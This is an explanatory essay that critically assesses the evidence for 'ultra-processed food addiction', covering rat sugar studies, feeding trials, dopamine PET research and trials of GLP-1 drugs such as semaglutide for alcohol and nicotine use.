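After the WHO rejected their proposal, supporters of the diagnosis set out to show that experts could agree on it. Between May 2023 and April 2024, four facilitators held 21 online workshops, and 37 of the 40 participants accepted the final statement. They agreed that people can become addicted to ultra-processed food, that this addiction is a substance use disorder, and that the main treatment should be abstaining from the foods that cause the problem.

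The facilitators, who all worked on food addiction, invited people from their own networks and from those people's networks. Participants had to have published or spoken on food addiction, and the facilitators excluded anyone working in the food or drug industries. Of the 51 people they approached, 11 declined.

Someone who thinks food addiction is a mistaken idea is less likely to build a career on it or to belong to a network of people who have. Unwin and colleagues acknowledge that this method may have left out divergent opinions and that participants were not anonymous to one another. The exercise shows that many specialists in food addiction can agree on a definition, but it is weak evidence that other psychiatrists would accept it.

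The participants argued about the name, and some preferred "food addiction" or "sugar addiction". The published consensus settled on "ultra-processed food addiction", the name used in its summary. But seven months later, *Ultra-processed food addiction* (Unwin, Wiss and Soto-Mota, 2025), an editorial with the same lead author, said that the participants had found common ground on "Ultra-processed Food Use Disorder", which follows the DSM's wording for drugs.

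Of the three people who rejected the statement, one objected to the name. The other two thought that the disorder was mainly behavioral.

### Eating addiction

The German psychiatrist Johannes Hebebrand and colleagues had argued in 2014 that people can become addicted to the behavior of eating. They proposed the term "eating addiction" because they saw little evidence that sugar, fat or any other nutrient acts on people as an addictive drug. People who overeat compulsively usually eat many different foods, and DSM-5 had just grouped gambling disorder, which involves no drug, with the addictions.

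Thompson and colleagues reply that people describe losing control over ice cream and pizza but not over beans. This shows that the food matters, but it doesn't show that the food works like a drug. Gamblers also find some games much harder to leave than others, and gambling disorder is still a behavioral addiction. Thompson and colleagues also report that cheese, nuts and bacon rank fairly high among the foods people eat addictively, although these foods can be minimally processed.

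Gearhardt and Hebebrand debated whether food can be addictive in the *American Journal of Clinical Nutrition* in 2021 and then published a joint statement. They agreed that some people eat in a way that resembles addiction, that the brain's reward systems play a part in overeating, and that cheap, heavily marketed processed food makes the problem worse. They still disagreed about whether the food itself is addictive, as Gearhardt argues. They can therefore support many of the same policies, but Gearhardt's view gives more reason to regulate particular products the way governments regulate tobacco.

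The addiction researcher Robert West has suggested the term "para-addiction" as a compromise for eating that has the core feature of addiction, but not strongly enough to deserve the name. Gearhardt and DiFeliceantonio, in *The risks of misclassifying addictive food substances as non-addictive*, object that tobacco companies benefited for decades when scientists called smoking "habit-forming". They point out that tobacco, like food, isn't very intoxicating and rarely causes overdoses. The history shows that a milder word can help an industry and that a product doesn't need to resemble heroin to be addictive, but not that the milder word is wrong for food.

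### Rats that binge on sugar

The idea that sugar is addictive draws heavily on rat experiments by Nicole Avena, Bartley Hoebel and colleagues at Princeton. They gave the rats no food for 12 hours a day, then ordinary chow and a sugar solution for the other 12. Over the following weeks, the rats drank more and more of the solution and began to binge as soon as it arrived.

The researchers then gave the rats naloxone, a drug that blocks opioids. The rats' teeth chattered and their paws trembled, as happens to rats in withdrawal from morphine. After two weeks without sugar, rats also worked harder to get it than before. Rats that could drink sugar at any time did not develop the same pattern of bingeing and withdrawal.

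Margaret Westwater, Paul Fletcher and Hisham Ziauddeen reviewed this research in 2016 and concluded that the schedule caused the addiction-like behavior. If sugar itself were addictive, rats with unlimited access should have shown signs of addiction too. Unwin and colleagues object that the review appeared in a supplement whose sponsor had ties to industry. Those ties are a reason to check the review's argument carefully, but they don't refute it.

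A better reply is that the schedule of access also matters for drugs, since rats that get cocaine in short bursts can become more motivated to take it than rats with steady access. The sugar experiments therefore show that sugar can produce some signs of addiction under certain conditions. Those conditions are more like eating nothing all day and bingeing at night than like always having cookies in the cupboard, which fits the view that dieting causes much addiction-like eating.

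Avena, Hoebel and colleagues later found that rats that binged on fatty food, including a mixture of fat and sugar, showed no withdrawal of the kind seen with sugar. This doesn't rule out addiction, which can occur without withdrawal, but it is some evidence against the theory that the combination of fat and carbohydrate is especially addictive. Avena is still convinced that certain foods can be addictive. *How do ultra-processed foods hook our brain?* (2026) summarizes a review she co-wrote of more than two decades of research.

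### Feeding trials of ultra-processed diets

Kevin Hall, then at the US National Institutes of Health, ran the best-known trial of ultra-processed food in people. In 2019 he and his colleagues reported on 20 adults who had lived in a hospital ward for four weeks, eating an ultra-processed diet for two weeks and a minimally processed diet for the other two, in random order. The researchers offered equal amounts of calories, sugar, fat, fiber and salt on both diets, and let people eat as much or as little as they liked.

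People ate about 500 calories a day more on the ultra-processed diet, and they gained 0.9 kg on it and lost 0.9 kg on the other diet. Because the researchers assigned the diets at random and measured what people ate, this is strong evidence that the ultra-processed diet caused the overeating, at least for two weeks.

Hall's trial is much weaker evidence of addiction. His team did not choose people who had trouble controlling their eating, and the extra calories were an average across ordinary volunteers. The result didn't depend on anyone trying and failing to cut down. When participants switched from the ultra-processed diet to the other one, they ate less, although they could eat as much as they wanted. They also rated the two diets as about equally pleasant, so a preference for the ultra-processed meals probably doesn't explain the difference.

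Eating speed and calorie density are simpler explanations. The participants ate the ultra-processed meals faster, perhaps because they were softer and easier to chew, and fullness takes time to develop, so faster eaters can eat more before they feel full. The solid food in those meals also had nearly twice as many calories per gram. Someone who eats the same weight of food at each meal will take in more calories if the food is denser, even without craving or loss of control.

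Hall's team began a second trial to separate these causes. In early results that Hall presented in 2024, people given ultra-processed meals that were both calorie-dense and rich in tempting combinations such as fat and sugar ate about 1,000 calories a day more than on the minimally processed diet. When the ultra-processed meals had neither feature, people ate about as much as on the minimally processed diet. If the final results agree, the extra eating is due to these properties of the food rather than to ultra-processing itself.

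Later trials also suggest that the type of ultra-processed food matters. In 2025 Samuel Dicken and colleagues at University College London reported a trial in which 55 adults were assigned to eat a minimally processed diet and a mostly ultra-processed diet at home for eight weeks each. Both diets met British guidelines for healthy eating. Participants lost about 2% of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1% on the ultra-processed one. Weight loss on the ultra-processed diet would be surprising if such food were generally addictive.

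A trial at Virginia Tech the same year looked more directly at control over eating. After two weeks on each diet, 27 people aged 18 to 25 could eat as much as they wanted from a buffet. The group ate about the same amount after both diets, but those aged 18 to 21 ate more after the ultra-processed diet and were more likely to keep snacking when they weren't hungry. Younger people may be more susceptible, but with so few participants, the difference between age groups could be due to chance.

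None of these trials tested whether people could stop eating when they had a good reason to. Researchers could recruit people with high and low scores on the Yale Food Addiction Scale, offer both groups the same tempting food, and pay them not to eat it. If the high scorers wanted the money but kept eating anyway, that would be much better evidence of addiction than eating an extra 500 calories a day.

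## What dopamine research shows about "dopamine hits"

The most popular explanation of how products hook people depends on dopamine. In this account, a like on Instagram or a bite of a cookie gives a "hit" of dopamine, and the hit feels good. After enough hits, the brain responds less, so the person needs more.

Versions of the account also appear in scientific journals. In *The addicted brain*, Hough, Friuli and colleagues (2026) call dopamine the "feel-good" neurotransmitter and write that ultra-processed foods hijack the brain's dopamine system. They say that chronic overeating can cause sustained dopamine release and then a loss of dopamine receptors, the molecules that dopamine attaches to. Researchers have tested each step of this account and found the least support for the claim that dopamine is pleasure.

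### What dopamine neurons signal

In the 1990s the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in macaque monkeys that were given juice. According to *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond*, the neurons fired faster when the juice was unexpected. If a visual signal regularly came before the juice, they responded to the signal instead of the juice. When the signal appeared but no juice followed, they fired more slowly than usual.

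The neurons seem to signal a reward prediction error:

error = reward received − reward expected

Suppose a monkey gets 8 drops of juice after a light comes on. After each trial, the number of drops it expects moves halfway toward the number it just received. On the fifth trial, the juice doesn't come.

| Trial | Drops expected | Drops received | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 | +8 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | +4 |
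| 3 | 6 | 8 | +2 |
| 4 | 7 | 8 | +1 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 0 | −7.5 |
| 6 | 3.75 | 8 | +4.25 |

The monkey gets the same juice on each of the first four trials, but the error shrinks from 8 to 1. Learning also slows, because the monkey has less left to learn. The light comes on without warning, and by the fifth trial it raises the monkey's expectation from zero to 7.5 drops. This increase is also a positive error, so the neurons come to fire at the light.

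*Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* reports that when a reward is late, dopamine neurons fire less at the moment it was due and more when it arrives.

If people respond to likes as monkeys respond to juice, a woman who expects 20 likes and gets 20 should have little dopamine response. If she gets 12, her dopamine neurons should fire less than usual. Likes would give her a "hit" only when they were better than she expected. Her strongest response may come when her phone buzzes, before she knows what the notification is.

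Unpredictable rewards keep producing prediction errors, because no expectation is right every time. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* measures uncertainty by the variance of the reward. For a reward of 1 that arrives with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at even odds, 0.09 at 90% and zero when the reward is certain. Rats are more attracted to a cue that predicts a reward half the time than to one that always does. Unpredictability may be part of the appeal of slot machines, and perhaps of likes, which vary from post to post, but it doesn't explain well why people finish a package of cookies, since the cookies all taste the same.

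Drugs may bypass this learning process, because they raise dopamine chemically even when the user knows what to expect. If a drug always added 3 to the prediction error, the error would still be 3 once the user's expectation matched the reward, so the expectation would keep rising. Nobody has shown that cookies or social media likes have this effect.

### Wanting without liking

In the 1980s most neuroscientists thought that dopamine produced pleasure. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* quotes one of them, Roy Wise, who wrote that the brain translates dopamine signals into "pleasure, euphoria, and 'yumminess'". Kent Berridge, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, believed this too until his experiments on rats contradicted it.

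Rats lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one, much as human babies do, so Berridge could use their faces to measure how much they liked a food. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the striatum, a deep brain region central to reward. These rats never ate or drank on their own, but they licked their lips as usual when researchers put a sweet solution into their mouths. They could also learn to dislike a sweet taste they had once liked.

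Raising dopamine increased rats' motivation for sweet food. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* reports that they ran more eagerly toward the food and ate more of it, but their faces showed no more enjoyment.

Berridge concluded that dopamine produces "wanting", also called incentive salience, which is the pull of a reward or a cue for it. A person can "want" something without being aware of it. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for salt water or another for a dose of cocaine too weak to feel. They said both buttons were worthless, but they pressed the cocaine button more often.

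Other human studies support this. Patients with Parkinson's disease have lost much of their dopamine, yet they give normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes. Some drugs for the disease stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and up to 45% of patients who take them may develop strong new urges, such as to gamble, shop, binge on food or watch pornography. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed alcohol use disorder wanted alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

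Most researchers who study emotion and the brain have therefore dropped the idea that dopamine is pleasure. This doesn't count in the products' favor, since a phone that its owner keeps wanting to check but rarely enjoys is arguably worse than one that gives pleasure. Wanting without enjoyment also fits the woman who regrets her evening on Instagram.

However, the most striking experiments changed dopamine with toxins, drugs or direct brain stimulation, which are much stronger interventions than an app. Robinson and Berridge originally proposed their theory of addiction only for drugs. They now think some people's brains may become oversensitive to cues for gambling, food or sex without any drug. Their main evidence is brain scans that show strong responses to such cues in people with these problems. As with the scans of drug users, the strong responses may have come before the problem.

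### Measuring dopamine in people

Researchers can't directly measure the dopamine passing between cells in a living person's brain, so they usually infer it from a PET scan. They inject a slightly radioactive substance called raclopride, which attaches to one type of dopamine receptor, D2. *Measurement of Striatal Dopamine Release Induced by Neuropsychological Stimulation* explains that dopamine and raclopride compete for these receptors. If the brain releases more dopamine, less raclopride can attach, and the scanner detects the drop.

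Stimulant drugs such as amphetamine reduce the binding of raclopride in the striatum by about 10–20%, and nicotine reduces it by about 5%. Two scans of the same person can differ by about 6% even when nothing has changed, so small effects are hard to detect in any one person. A scan can also last more than an hour, whereas a dopamine neuron's burst of firing is over in less than a second, so no standard PET scan could pick out the response to a single like on social media.

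The claim that video games release as much dopamine as amphetamine comes from a 1998 study by Matthias Koepp and colleagues. According to *Internet and Gaming Addiction*, they scanned eight men aged 36 to 46 at rest and while the men steered a tank through a game for money. Raclopride binding was lower during the game, a change similar to that after an injection of amphetamine or methylphenidate (Ritalin). The review calls this finding "of immense significance" because it allows a biochemical comparison between gaming and drugs.

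A study of eight men is too small to support that conclusion. During the game the men were also moving their hands, concentrating, learning and hoping to win money, and comparing the game with rest can't separate the effects of these. Learning a movement, as a beginner at the piano does, may be enough by itself to release dopamine. In *Changes in Striatal Dopamine Release Associated with Human Motor-Skill Acquisition*, raclopride binding in part of the striatum was lower when people started to practice a skill than after they had learned it.

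### The milkshake study

In *Brain dopamine responses to ultra-processed milkshakes are highly variable* (2025), Valerie Darcey, Kevin Hall and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health reported a much larger test of the idea that ultra-processed food causes a drug-like dopamine surge. The 50 participants were healthy adults aged 18 to 45 with a body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in meters) of 20 to 45. A BMI of 30 or more counts as obesity.

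Participants spent several days on a standard diet. After an overnight fast, they had a first raclopride scan, then had five minutes to drink a 418-calorie vanilla milkshake. A second scan began 30 minutes after they started drinking. The team had predicted that dopamine would rise, but less in people with more body fat.

Neither prediction held. Average binding in the striatum was 2.9 both before and after the milkshake, and no part of the striatum showed a significant change. The response did not correlate significantly with BMI (0.08) or body fat percentage (0.16).

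Dopamine responses varied widely between people. Those whose dopamine seemed to rise rated the milkshake as more pleasant than the others did (73 versus 48 on a 100-point scale) and wanted more of it. Larger responses were also associated with a bigger drop in hunger.

On their last day at the clinic, participants could eat as much as they liked from a buffet. Those who had responded more to the milkshake tended to eat more chocolate chip cookies, but not more of the other food. The correlation for the striatum as a whole was about 0.28, which accounts for only about 8% of the variation in cookie intake and was just short of statistical significance. It was somewhat stronger in two smaller regions. The team looked at many such relationships without predicting them, so this result needs to be repeated.

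In The Hill's *Food addiction is not a political issue*, the addiction psychiatrist Claire Wilcox suggests that the link with cookies could reflect addictive processes in some participants. It could also mean that people who like sweet, fatty food respond more to it.

Smaller studies have reported that milkshakes do release dopamine. One was *Milkshake Acutely Stimulates Dopamine Release in Ventral and Dorsal Striatum* (Carnell, Steele and colleagues, 2023), a pilot with 11 people. Darcey's team suspects these results were due to chance, which is plausible with so few participants. But timing could also explain some of the disagreement. *Time-dependent assessment of stimulus-evoked regional dopamine release* used a newer method that follows the raclopride signal minute by minute, and found both an immediate and a delayed response to a milkshake. Darcey's second scan started too late to catch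 an immediate response to the taste, which is what people usually mean by a "hit".

Another concern is that the milkshake scan always came second. *Levodopa effects on [11C]raclopride binding in the resting human brain*, a study of ten adults, found that measured dopamine release fell between the first and second scans of the day, even when people received a placebo. A similar fall could have hidden a small rise after the milkshake, but it is much less likely to have hidden one as large as amphetamine's.

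Nicole Avena, who ran the rat experiments on sugar, replied in a letter with Gold and Gearhardt, who also support the food addiction diagnosis. In *Missed signals* (2025), they argue that PET imaging may fail to capture how addictive these foods are. Avena added in ConsumerAffairs' *Just how addictive is ultra-processed food?* that people can eat compulsively even if scans show no special sign of addiction.

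Avena is right about this, because doctors diagnose addiction from behavior. Wilcox makes the same point with nicotine, which is plainly addictive although some PET studies have found no dopamine response to it. But the argument also weakens the case for food addiction, because supporters have often cited a dopamine surge, which can't be strong evidence of addiction if its absence isn't evidence against it. Hough and colleagues, who include Avena, call raised dopamine a well-known hallmark of drug addiction and say that sugary processed food has a similar effect.

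According to the radiology news site AuntMinnie, Darcey's team says its results call into question only how ultra-processed food might cause addiction, not whether it can. The team excluded people with a history of eating disorders or addiction, and few participants showed signs of food addiction, so the scans provide little evidence about people who feel unable to stop eating cookies.

Hall retired early from the institutes in April 2025, saying officials had stopped him from speaking freely to reporters about the study. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had publicly described ultra-processed food as addictive.

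### Do repeated hits wear the system out?

The best-known evidence that overeating wears out the dopamine system is a 2001 study by Gene-Jack Wang and colleagues. They scanned ten severely obese people, with an average BMI of 51, and ten people of roughly normal weight. The obese group had fewer available dopamine D2 receptors, as other researchers had found in drug users. Overeating may have reduced the number of receptors, or people born with fewer receptors may have got less reward from food and eaten more to make up for it.

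Later studies gave mixed results. Pak and Nummenmaa (2023), in *Brain dopamine receptor system is not altered in obesity*, pooled nine studies. Among those that defined obesity as a BMI above 30, the average difference between obese and lean people was zero. The margin of error was 0.69 SD in either direction, so a moderate difference either way is still possible.

Ribeiro, Maia and colleagues (2023), in *Striatal dopamine D2-like receptors availability in obesity*, also found no overall difference, but they found lower receptor availability in studies of people with a BMI of 40 or more. Wang's result may therefore hold for severe obesity, but it doesn't describe most people who are overweight.

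The scans are also hard to interpret. Raclopride binding can be low because a person has fewer receptors, because the receptors bind raclopride less strongly, or because more dopamine is already occupying them. Low binding could therefore indicate either a weakened dopamine system or an unusually active one.

If overeating reduced the number of dopamine receptors, that number might recover after weight-loss surgery. Ribeiro and colleagues found only three usable studies of this, with 11, 5 and 5 patients. Receptor availability rose in two and fell in one.

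Genetic studies can also test whether having few D2 receptors makes people overeat. People with a common gene variant called Taq1A A1 have up to 30% fewer of these receptors, according to *Dopamine Genes (DRD2/ANKK1-TaqA1 and DRD4-7R) and Executive Function*, so they should weigh more if the idea is right. Several studies cited in *Do Dopaminergic Impairments Underlie Physical Inactivity in People with Obesity?* found more obesity among carriers. But when the psychologists David Benton and Hayley Young pooled 33 studies in 2016, carriers and non-carriers had the same average BMI. This is good evidence against the idea that people overeat because they were born with fewer receptors, but weaker evidence about whether overeating reduces receptors later.

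Hough and colleagues cite a study of rats fed sugar on a schedule like the one in Avena's experiments. After 30 days, D2 binding had fallen in one part of the striatum, but binding to D1, another dopamine receptor, had risen elsewhere. They also cite a study of 120 adults in which people who met the criteria for food addiction tended to have genes linked to stronger dopamine signaling. That fits poorly with the theory that people with food addiction eat to make up for a weak dopamine response. If researchers treat both strong and weak dopamine signaling as signs of food addiction, almost no result could be evidence against it.

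Even for drugs, scientists disagree about whether repeated use weakens the dopamine system. Robinson and Berridge think it makes vulnerable people's dopamine systems react more strongly to drug cues, and that this can last for years. They suggest some studies miss this effect because participants don't associate a laboratory with taking drugs. Flight attendants who smoke, for example, typically crave a cigarette only toward the end of a long flight.

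"Dopamine fasting" means giving up phones, snacks and other pleasures for a day or so to try to reset the brain. There is no good evidence that this restores dopamine receptors, and if Robinson and Berridge are right, a day is far too short to undo a sensitivity that lasts for years. A break from the phone may still help someone notice or interrupt a habit, whether or not it affects dopamine.

### "The same circuits as cocaine"

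Sugar and social media activate the same brain circuits as cocaine, as people often say, but this proves little because those circuits respond to rewards in general. Hough and colleagues themselves say that music, time with loved ones and a home-cooked meal release dopamine. In a PET study of seven people, raclopride binding fell after they ate a favorite meal, a sign of dopamine release.

A finding supports a theory only when it would be less likely if the theory were false. Cookies should activate the reward system whether they are addictive or merely delicious, so the activation doesn't help distinguish between the two.

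*Now is the time to recognize and respond to addiction* claims that, in the reward system, ultra-processed foods have more in common with addictive drugs than with natural foods. To test this, researchers could scan the same people after a milkshake, a home-cooked meal with the same number of calories, and a dose of nicotine, in random order. Darcey's team compared the milkshake only with fasting, so even a clear response would not have shown that processing caused it.

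It would also help to compare people who have lost control of their eating with people who eat just as much but haven't. To find out whether the food changes the brain, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different diets and scan them before and after. They would then need to check whether any change in dopamine predicted trouble stopping.

The best evidence would come from changing dopamine activity and seeing what people do. The Parkinson's drugs come closest to this, and they show that stimulating the dopamine system strongly enough can make people compulsively pursue things that contain no drug. Researchers have not shown that a snack or an app can stimulate it nearly as strongly.

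## What appetite drugs show about food and drug craving

Semaglutide (sold as Ozempic and Wegovy) is a GLP-1 receptor agonist. Some people who take it for obesity or diabetes notice that they also lose interest in alcohol or cigarettes. Supporters of a food addiction diagnosis take these reports as a sign that overeating and drug addiction have a common cause.

### How the drugs reduce appetite

After a meal, cells in the intestine release GLP-1, the hormone these drugs imitate. The hindbrain makes it too, as Yammine, Kosten and colleagues (2018) explain in *Exenatide once weekly for smoking cessation*. The natural hormone breaks down within minutes, but a dose of semaglutide keeps working for about a week.

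The drugs slow stomach emptying, so people feel full sooner and for longer. They also act on the hindbrain, which handles signals of fullness and nausea, and on the hypothalamus, where they stimulate hunger-suppressing neurons and inhibit hunger-causing ones.

It is less clear how GLP-1 drugs affect reward circuits. In mice, semaglutide enters parts of the hindbrain and hypothalamus where the blood-brain barrier is leaky, but little of it reaches the striatum. It may still influence the striatum through neurons that connect these regions. Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2026) write in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Daily Cigarette Use* that GLP-1 drugs weaken the dopamine response to nicotine in animals. *GLP‐1 at the Metabolic–Cognitive Interface* reports that exenatide, an older GLP-1 drug, reduced the striatum's response to alcohol cues in people with alcohol use disorder.

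### Food noise

Patients often say that the drugs quiet "food noise", meaning persistent, unwanted thoughts about food. In 2025 researchers published a Food Noise Questionnaire with five statements, including one about being distracted by thoughts of food. Novo Nordisk, which makes semaglutide, surveyed 550 Americans taking it for their weight. About 62% remembered thinking about food constantly before they started, and 16% said they still did. The survey relied on people's memories and had no comparison group.

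Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania observed the brain more directly, through electrodes they had implanted in the striatum of a woman with severe obesity who also took a related drug, tirzepatide. For a few months her preoccupation with food nearly disappeared, and so did a pattern of brain activity that had accompanied such preoccupation in two other patients. Both returned after about five months, although she was still taking the drug. This suggests that appetite drugs can affect the reward system, at least for a while, but she was only one patient.

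Food noise isn't necessarily a sign of addiction, since a hungry dieter also thinks about food all day.

### Trials with heavy drinkers

These are the main trials for alcohol use disorder that researchers had reported by late 2026:

| Drug | People | Weeks | Main outcome | Result against placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exenatide (2022) | 127 | 26 | Heavy drinking days | No significant difference |
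| Semaglutide, low dose (2025) | 48 | 9 | Alcohol drunk in a laboratory | Lower |
| Semaglutide, full dose (2026) | 108 | 26 | Heavy drinking days | Lower |
| Semaglutide tablets (2026) | 50 | 8 | Craving after seeing alcohol cues | No significant difference |
| Pemvidutide (2026) | 100 | 24 | Heavy drinking days | Lower |

Klausen, Jensen and colleagues (2022) ran the first of these trials, reported in *Exenatide once weekly for alcohol use disorder*. Only 58 of the 127 patients completed it, according to *Searching for New Pharmacological Treatments of Alcohol Use Disorder (AUD)*. Exenatide seemed to help patients with obesity, according to *Effects of glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonists on psychiatric disorders*. But a drug that fails overall can easily appear to work in one subgroup by chance. At a six-month follow-up, the exenatide group as a whole scored 5 points worse than the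 placebo group on a 40-point test of harmful drinking, according to *Efficacy and Safety of Glucagon‐Like Peptide‐1 Agonists for Psychiatric Symptoms*.

*Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder* (Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues, 2025) reports on people who were not seeking treatment. Those on semaglutide reported less craving and had fewer drinks on the days they drank. According to HMP Global Learning Network, they did not drink on fewer days, and their average intake over all days did not fall significantly.

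The strongest evidence comes from the full-dose trial, which Klausen, Justesen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder*. Because of the exenatide result, they enrolled only people with obesity. A heavy drinking day meant at least 48 grams of alcohol for a woman or 60 grams for a man, which is about four-fifths of a bottle of wine. At the start, participants had about 17 such days in 30. The share of heavy drinking days fell by 41 percentage points with semaglutide and 26 with placebo. Adjusted for how much people drank at the start, the difference was 13.7 points, or about four days a month.

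Some participants may have guessed their treatment, because semaglutide often causes weight loss and nausea. Five people on placebo left the trial after obtaining semaglutide elsewhere. Guessing could have influenced what people reported, but results from a blood test for a substance that forms when people drink also improved with semaglutide. In the placebo group, reported drinking fell by nearly half while the average blood result did not change, so some of that group's reported improvement may not have been real.

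Joseph Schacht's trial of semaglutide tablets had no such blood test. Participants taking the drug reported fewer heavy drinking days, but the trial did not meet its main outcome, according to AJMC's *Can Oral Semaglutide Reduce Heavy Drinking in Alcohol Use Disorder?* (2026).

Pemvidutide also acts on receptors for another hormone, glucagon, so its results can't be credited to GLP-1 alone. Its maker, Altimmune, reported that patients on the drug cut their heavy drinking by 4.2 days a week, compared with 2.75 on placebo, according to Fierce Biotech. The blood marker fell by 38% with the drug and rose by 6% on placebo. Tundra Space's *RECLAIM STUDY* lists overweight or obesity as an entry requirement, so this trial, like the others from 2026, provides little evidence about thinner drinkers. Eli Lilly is running two much larger trials of a similar drug, with 1,100 people each. DataLookout's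 *A Study of Brenipatide in Participants With Moderate-to-Severe Alcohol Use Disorder* gives April 2028 as the expected date for the main results of one of them.

### Trials for nicotine and opioids

The results for smoking are weaker. In a pilot trial with 84 smokers, adding exenatide to standard treatment raised the share who had quit after six weeks by 19.5 percentage points, according to *Glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonists (GLP-1RAs) as treatment for nicotine cessation*. But a trial of a related drug, dulaglutide, with 255 smokers found almost no difference. A year after the trial began, 32% of each group were not smoking.

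In their 2026 trial, Hendershot and colleagues gave semaglutide to 12 smokers who weren't trying to quit and a placebo to 12 others. Craving fell more with semaglutide, but the number of cigarettes smoked per day did not. The team had wanted 36 participants, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Klausen's full-dose trial found no effect on smoking either, though only 31 of its participants smoked.

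There is very little trial evidence for opioids. Researchers at Penn State gave liraglutide, another GLP-1 drug, or a placebo to 20 patients in residential treatment. Science News' *Taking a weight-loss drug reduced a craving for opioids* reported that early results showed less craving with liraglutide. In July 2026, DecenTrialz's *Semaglutide Weekly Injection to Reduce Illicit Opioid Use* still listed a larger trial as needing 200 participants.

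### What health records add

Studies of health records are far larger. *Glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonists and risk of substance use disorders* (Cai, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 606,434 US veterans with type 2 diabetes to compare those who started a GLP-1 drug with those who started an SGLT-2 inhibitor, another kind of diabetes medicine. During up to three years of follow-up, those on GLP-1 drugs were less likely to develop a disorder involving alcohol (18% lower risk), cannabis (14%), cocaine (20%), nicotine (20%) or opioids (25%). This meant about 5.6 fewer new alcohol disorders and 0.9 fewer new opioid disorders per 1,000 people. Among veterans who already had a substance use disorder, deaths related to it were half as common with a GLP-1 drug, or about 1.5 fewer per 1,000.

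The main difficulty is that doctors and patients chose the drugs. GLP-1 drugs carry a warning about inflammation of the pancreas, which heavy drinking can cause, so a doctor might avoid them for a patient who drinks too much. Suppose that 10% of patients on GLP-1 drugs and 14% of those on the other medicine are heavy drinkers whose records don't mention it. If 15% of heavy drinkers and 1% of everyone else later get a diagnosis, there would be 24 diagnoses per 1,000 patients on GLP-1 drugs and about 30 per 1,000 on the other medicine. The GLP-1 drugs would appear to cut the risk by 19% even if they had no effect.

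Doctors may also have avoided giving SGLT-2 inhibitors to heavy drinkers, because heavy drinking makes a dangerous side effect of those drugs more likely. That would bias the comparison in the other direction. Cai and colleagues adjusted for many recorded differences and excluded patients with recent pancreatitis, but they couldn't adjust for what doctors knew and didn't record. The reductions were fairly similar for every substance, which could mean that the drugs reduce craving in general, or that the patients who got them were more careful about their health.

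Treatment records are also an imperfect guide to behavior. A study of 222,942 smokers with diabetes, described in ACP's *Semaglutide shows promise for smoking cessation* (2024), found that those on semaglutide had fewer medical visits for tobacco use disorder. But they also received less of the care that would indicate an attempt to quit, so they may have needed less help, or fewer of them may have been trying.

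In a 2026 survey of American adults, nearly half of those who drank when they started a GLP-1 drug said they cut back within three months (Gray, 2026, *Adults started GLP-1 drugs—then noticed an unexpected change in one habit*). Some might have cut back without the drug, since people trying to lose weight often give up alcohol to avoid its calories.

### From a shared treatment to a shared disorder

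The argument for food addiction based on these drugs has four steps:

1. The drugs make people eat less.
2. They also make people use less of addictive drugs.
3. So overeating and drug use share a mechanism.
4. So overeating can be an addiction.

The drugs clearly reduce eating. In a trial of nearly 2,000 adults, people lost about 15% of their weight in 68 weeks on semaglutide and 2% on placebo. The claim about addictive drugs is fairly well supported for alcohol in people with obesity, uncertain for nicotine and mostly untested for opioids.

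Whether eating and drug use share a mechanism is harder to establish, because nausea alone may make people eat less and drink less alcohol. In the full-dose trial, 57% of the semaglutide group had nausea, against 7% on placebo, and 24% developed an aversion to food, against 2%. Klausen and colleagues doubt that nausea explains the drop in drinking, because the nausea usually passed while drinking stayed down. But they didn't measure nausea systematically, so they couldn't check whether the people who felt sickest cut back most. Schacht's trial is better evidence against this explanation, since side effects were about as common in both groups and the groups did not differ in weight change.

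Slower stomach emptying could also make alcohol less rewarding. In a small study at Virginia Tech, people on GLP-1 drugs had a slower rise in breath alcohol after a drink and felt less drunk. Slower emptying can't explain why smokers crave cigarettes less, or why the drugs make cocaine less rewarding to animals, so the drugs probably affect the brain's reward system.

Klausen and colleagues also found that people who lost more weight on semaglutide tended to cut heavy drinking more, with a correlation of 0.40. The placebo group showed no such correlation, so the calories saved by drinking less probably don't explain it. A shared mechanism might, but so might differences in dose. Some participants couldn't tolerate the full dose, and they may have lost less weight and cut heavy drinking less as a result, even if the two effects have separate causes.

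A shared mechanism wouldn't be enough to show that overeating is an addiction. A drug that dulled motivation in general would make people drink, eat and garden less, but that wouldn't make gardening an addiction. It isn't clear how far GLP-1 drugs dull motivation in this way. Hendershot and colleagues found no effect on depression scores in their trial with drinkers, and in Klausen's trial psychological health improved slightly more with semaglutide than with placebo. These results count against a severe loss of pleasure, but neither team tested how hard people would work for money or music.

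The drugs also affect people who have no disorder. Dulaglutide reduced drinking among 151 smokers who drank but did not have alcohol use disorder. If ordinary drinkers also respond to a drug, a response can't show that someone is addicted.

Naltrexone, which blocks opioid receptors, treats several conditions. Doctors prescribe it for opioid use disorder, alcohol use disorder and, in combination with the antidepressant bupropion, obesity. Some doctors also use it for gambling disorder and for severe itching caused by liver disease. The body's own opioids play some part in most of these conditions, but that doesn't make itching an addiction. Naltrexone also works differently in the two drug disorders. It stops heroin from acting on the brain, whereas in drinkers it blocks opioids that the brain releases in response to alcohol.

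The evidence from GLP-1 drugs therefore makes food addiction somewhat more plausible, because it suggests that food and alcohol cravings overlap in the brain. It doesn't show that anyone has lost control of their eating, which supporters of the diagnosis have to establish with other evidence.

### Willpower and irresistible food

The choice model is compatible with these results. Semaglutide could influence a drinker's choice as a payment for staying sober does, but by making drinking less attractive rather than making sobriety more attractive. A drinker who took it would still be choosing whether to drink.

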